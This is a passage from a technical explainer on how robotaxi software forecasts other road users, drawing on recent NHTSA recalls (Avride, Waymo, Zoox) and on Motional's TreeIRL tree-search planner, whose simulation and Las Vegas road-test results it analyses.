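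In some later recalls involving other road users, it is unclear whether a bad forecast was the cause. In August 2026, the operator Avride recalled 223 vehicles because their software may change lanes or merge without yielding or keeping a safe distance (NHTSA, 2026). Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) traces the recall to an investigation that began in May and cited 21 incidents. When a car merges into another, its software may have wrongly predicted that the other driver would brake, but it may also have missed the other car or accepted too small a gap. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), which opened the investigation, also lists failures to avoid objects in the road, which need not involve a forecast of anyone's behavior.

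A Waymo recall from December 2025 is mostly about a traffic rule, but it also involves a wrong model of another vehicle. Waymo's cars could stop for a school bus and then drive on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software could determine that the car was in the bus's way and should move.

This case is also a reason to be cautious about companies' assurances that a problem will not recur. Waymo updated 3,067 vehicles, but the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, is examining incidents with school buses in Austin from January 2026, after the recall. In November, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reported that NHTSA was questioning whether the fix had worked.

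### Which errors reach a recall report

These filings don't show whether the car was using online search, a trained policy or a mixture. Cruise wrote that its system had to decide between two risks, and Zoox wrote that its vehicle may plan a path based on a wrong prediction. Both descriptions suggest that the system uses a forecast to choose a maneuver, but many kinds of planner do that.

The way companies identify a cause also skews the evidence. Engineers can find a wrong forecast in the logs only if the software produces forecasts, and a policy such as CaRL or GIGAFLOW outputs only actions. If such a policy pulled out in front of a bus because the traffic it trained with always yielded, the company would probably report a failure to yield, not a prediction error. Recalls that mention prediction will therefore mostly involve systems with a separate prediction component, even if other systems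 make the same mistakes as often.

Recall reports are also poor evidence of how often forecasts fail, because they omit correct forecasts and many errors lead to no crash. For example, a car may wait because it wrongly expects nobody to let it merge. Even when it merges after wrongly expecting someone to let it in, a driver who brakes in time can prevent a crash.

### A tree search on real streets

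A published road test offers more detail than the recalls do. *TreeIRL* describes a planner from the robotaxi developer Motional, which calls it the first planner based on Monte Carlo tree search to drive on public roads. It works in four steps:

1. A neural network forecasts the movements of other road users over the next 8 seconds. The planner keeps only the most probable forecast for each.
2. A tree search with 400 iterations looks for good ways to control the ego vehicle's speed. Every half second of simulated time, it can choose among five rates of change in acceleration, from −2 to 2 m/s³.
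3. The planner takes the 100 most promising branches and completes each one with IDM.
4. A second network, trained by inverse reinforcement learning on 1,360 hours of expert driving, picks the candidate that looks most human.

The search looks for safety and progress, while the learned score mainly makes the ride more comfortable.

TreeIRL's search assumes that other road users follow their forecasts no matter what the ego vehicle does. Motional chose this assumption because simulating their reactions would have taken too long. It is usually reasonable when following a car, since the driver ahead has little reason to respond to the car behind, but it would be a poor one for a merge, because the rear driver in the search could never make room. TreeIRL avoids that problem by controlling only its speed along the center of its lane and never changing lanes.

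The restriction also makes the search fast enough for a real car. Performance stopped improving at about 400 iterations, which took 10 milliseconds on a single processor thread, within the target of 100 milliseconds or less.

TreeIRL uses only the most probable forecast, so it could be overconfident in the way that Zoox's system was in its crash. Motional suggests that future versions could average the reward over several forecasts, or replace the fixed forecasts with reactive traffic such as GIGAFLOW's.

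Motional also trained an RL policy for the same task, using PPO and 40 million steps, and tried it both alone and inside the search. Inside the search, the policy made the car more cautious, with fewer collisions but less progress. A search that used the policy at every stage was also slow, taking 912 milliseconds.

*TreeIRL* reports that search improved both safety and progress over the policy alone. However, the policy received data only about the vehicle directly ahead, so it could not anticipate a car cutting in from the next lane. The search could, because it had forecasts for that car. Perfect search and perfect training are equivalent only when both have the same information, so this result is better evidence for the value of forecasts than for the value of search.

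### From simulation to Las Vegas

Motional first compared TreeIRL with six other planners in 7,051 nuPlan scenes from Las Vegas, using log replay:

- plain IDM;
- the tree search alone, without the learned score;
- PBP, a forecasting network trained by imitation, which drove by following its own forecast for the ego vehicle;
- DriveIRL, which applies the learned score to a fixed set of candidate speed profiles;
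- DriveIRL-Safe, which first removes candidates that seem likely to cause a collision;
- Motional's own version of GIGAFLOW, whose original code is not public.

Most of the planners had about one at-fault collision per 100 scenes. IDM had two and PBP had five. Motional's copy of GIGAFLOW was no worse than average on collisions, but it left the drivable area 11 times per 100 scenes and scored 0.38 for comfort, while the others scored at least 0.92. The original GIGAFLOW policy had done much better on nuPlan, so the cause may be Motional's copy or the new setting. Motional dropped IDM, PBP and GIGAFLOW at this stage, so the road test included no policy trained by RL.

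The four remaining planners drove 536 miles in total on public roads in Las Vegas. TreeIRL drove half of those miles. A safety driver took over whenever the car seemed unsafe. The takeover counts below are calculated from the published miles per takeover.

| | Tree search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL-Safe | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions per 100 difficult cut-ins, nuPlan | 31 | 34 | 16 | 19 |
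| Front collisions per 100 scenes, full-system simulation | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Miles on the road | 115.8 | 64.3 | 87.9 | 268.4 |
| Safety takeovers | 15 | 45 | 13 | 15 |
| Miles per takeover | 7.7 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 17.9 |
| Takeovers because of a cut-in | 0 | 12 | 2 | 0 |

The simulations correctly ranked DriveIRL as the least safe of the four planners but did not show which was safest. DriveIRL-Safe matched or slightly beat TreeIRL on simulated collisions, yet on the road it needed a takeover 2.6 times as often. In simulated cut-ins, the tree search alone had almost twice as many collisions as DriveIRL-Safe. It needed no takeovers for real cut-ins, but two events in 88 miles are too few to establish that the ranking reverses on the road.

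Comfort rankings also changed between simulation and the road. DriveIRL was smoother than TreeIRL in simulation, but on the road the test team noted discomfort every 1.7 miles with DriveIRL and every 2.4 miles with TreeIRL. Motional thinks the change is mainly because takeovers often involve sudden braking.

The differences in safety were also much larger on the road. DriveIRL needed 25 takeovers in 64 miles to avoid hitting the car ahead, while TreeIRL needed none in 268 miles. *TreeIRL* reports this as an advantage of about two orders of magnitude. For all safety takeovers, the advantage was about 12-fold.

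Part of the gap between simulation and road results arises because simulations measure collisions, while road tests measure takeovers by the safety driver. Safety drivers take over when a situation feels dangerous, before they know whether a collision would follow. Motional later simulated the takeovers and found that a substantial number of the situations would not have ended in a crash even without the takeover.

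All four planners used the same forecasting network, so the 12-fold difference must come mostly from how they used its forecasts. This fits the earlier finding that some planners cannot benefit from a good forecast.

Motional also tested two versions of the software that converts a planned path into commands for the car. The tree search braked harshly once every 5 miles with the slower version and once every 9 miles with the faster one. Motional suspects that the search kept requesting more braking because it assumed the car had carried out its previous commands, and that by the time the slower software caught up, the plan called for a sudden stop. If so, the search mispredicted the car's own response rather than other traffic. DriveIRL, which starts each plan from the car's measured position, did better with the slower version, so Motional used the better version for each planner in the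 comparison.

The mileage is too small to measure rare prediction failures. With no cut-in takeovers in 268 miles, the true rate could still be as high as about one per 90 miles, and the published results omit the number of cut-ins. Of TreeIRL's 15 takeovers, 4 were at traffic lights, and none of the other 11 was recorded as caused by a cut-in or a failure to keep distance. The test also never required the planner to persuade another driver to make room, the situation in which the simulated planners in earlier sections depended most on their traffic models.
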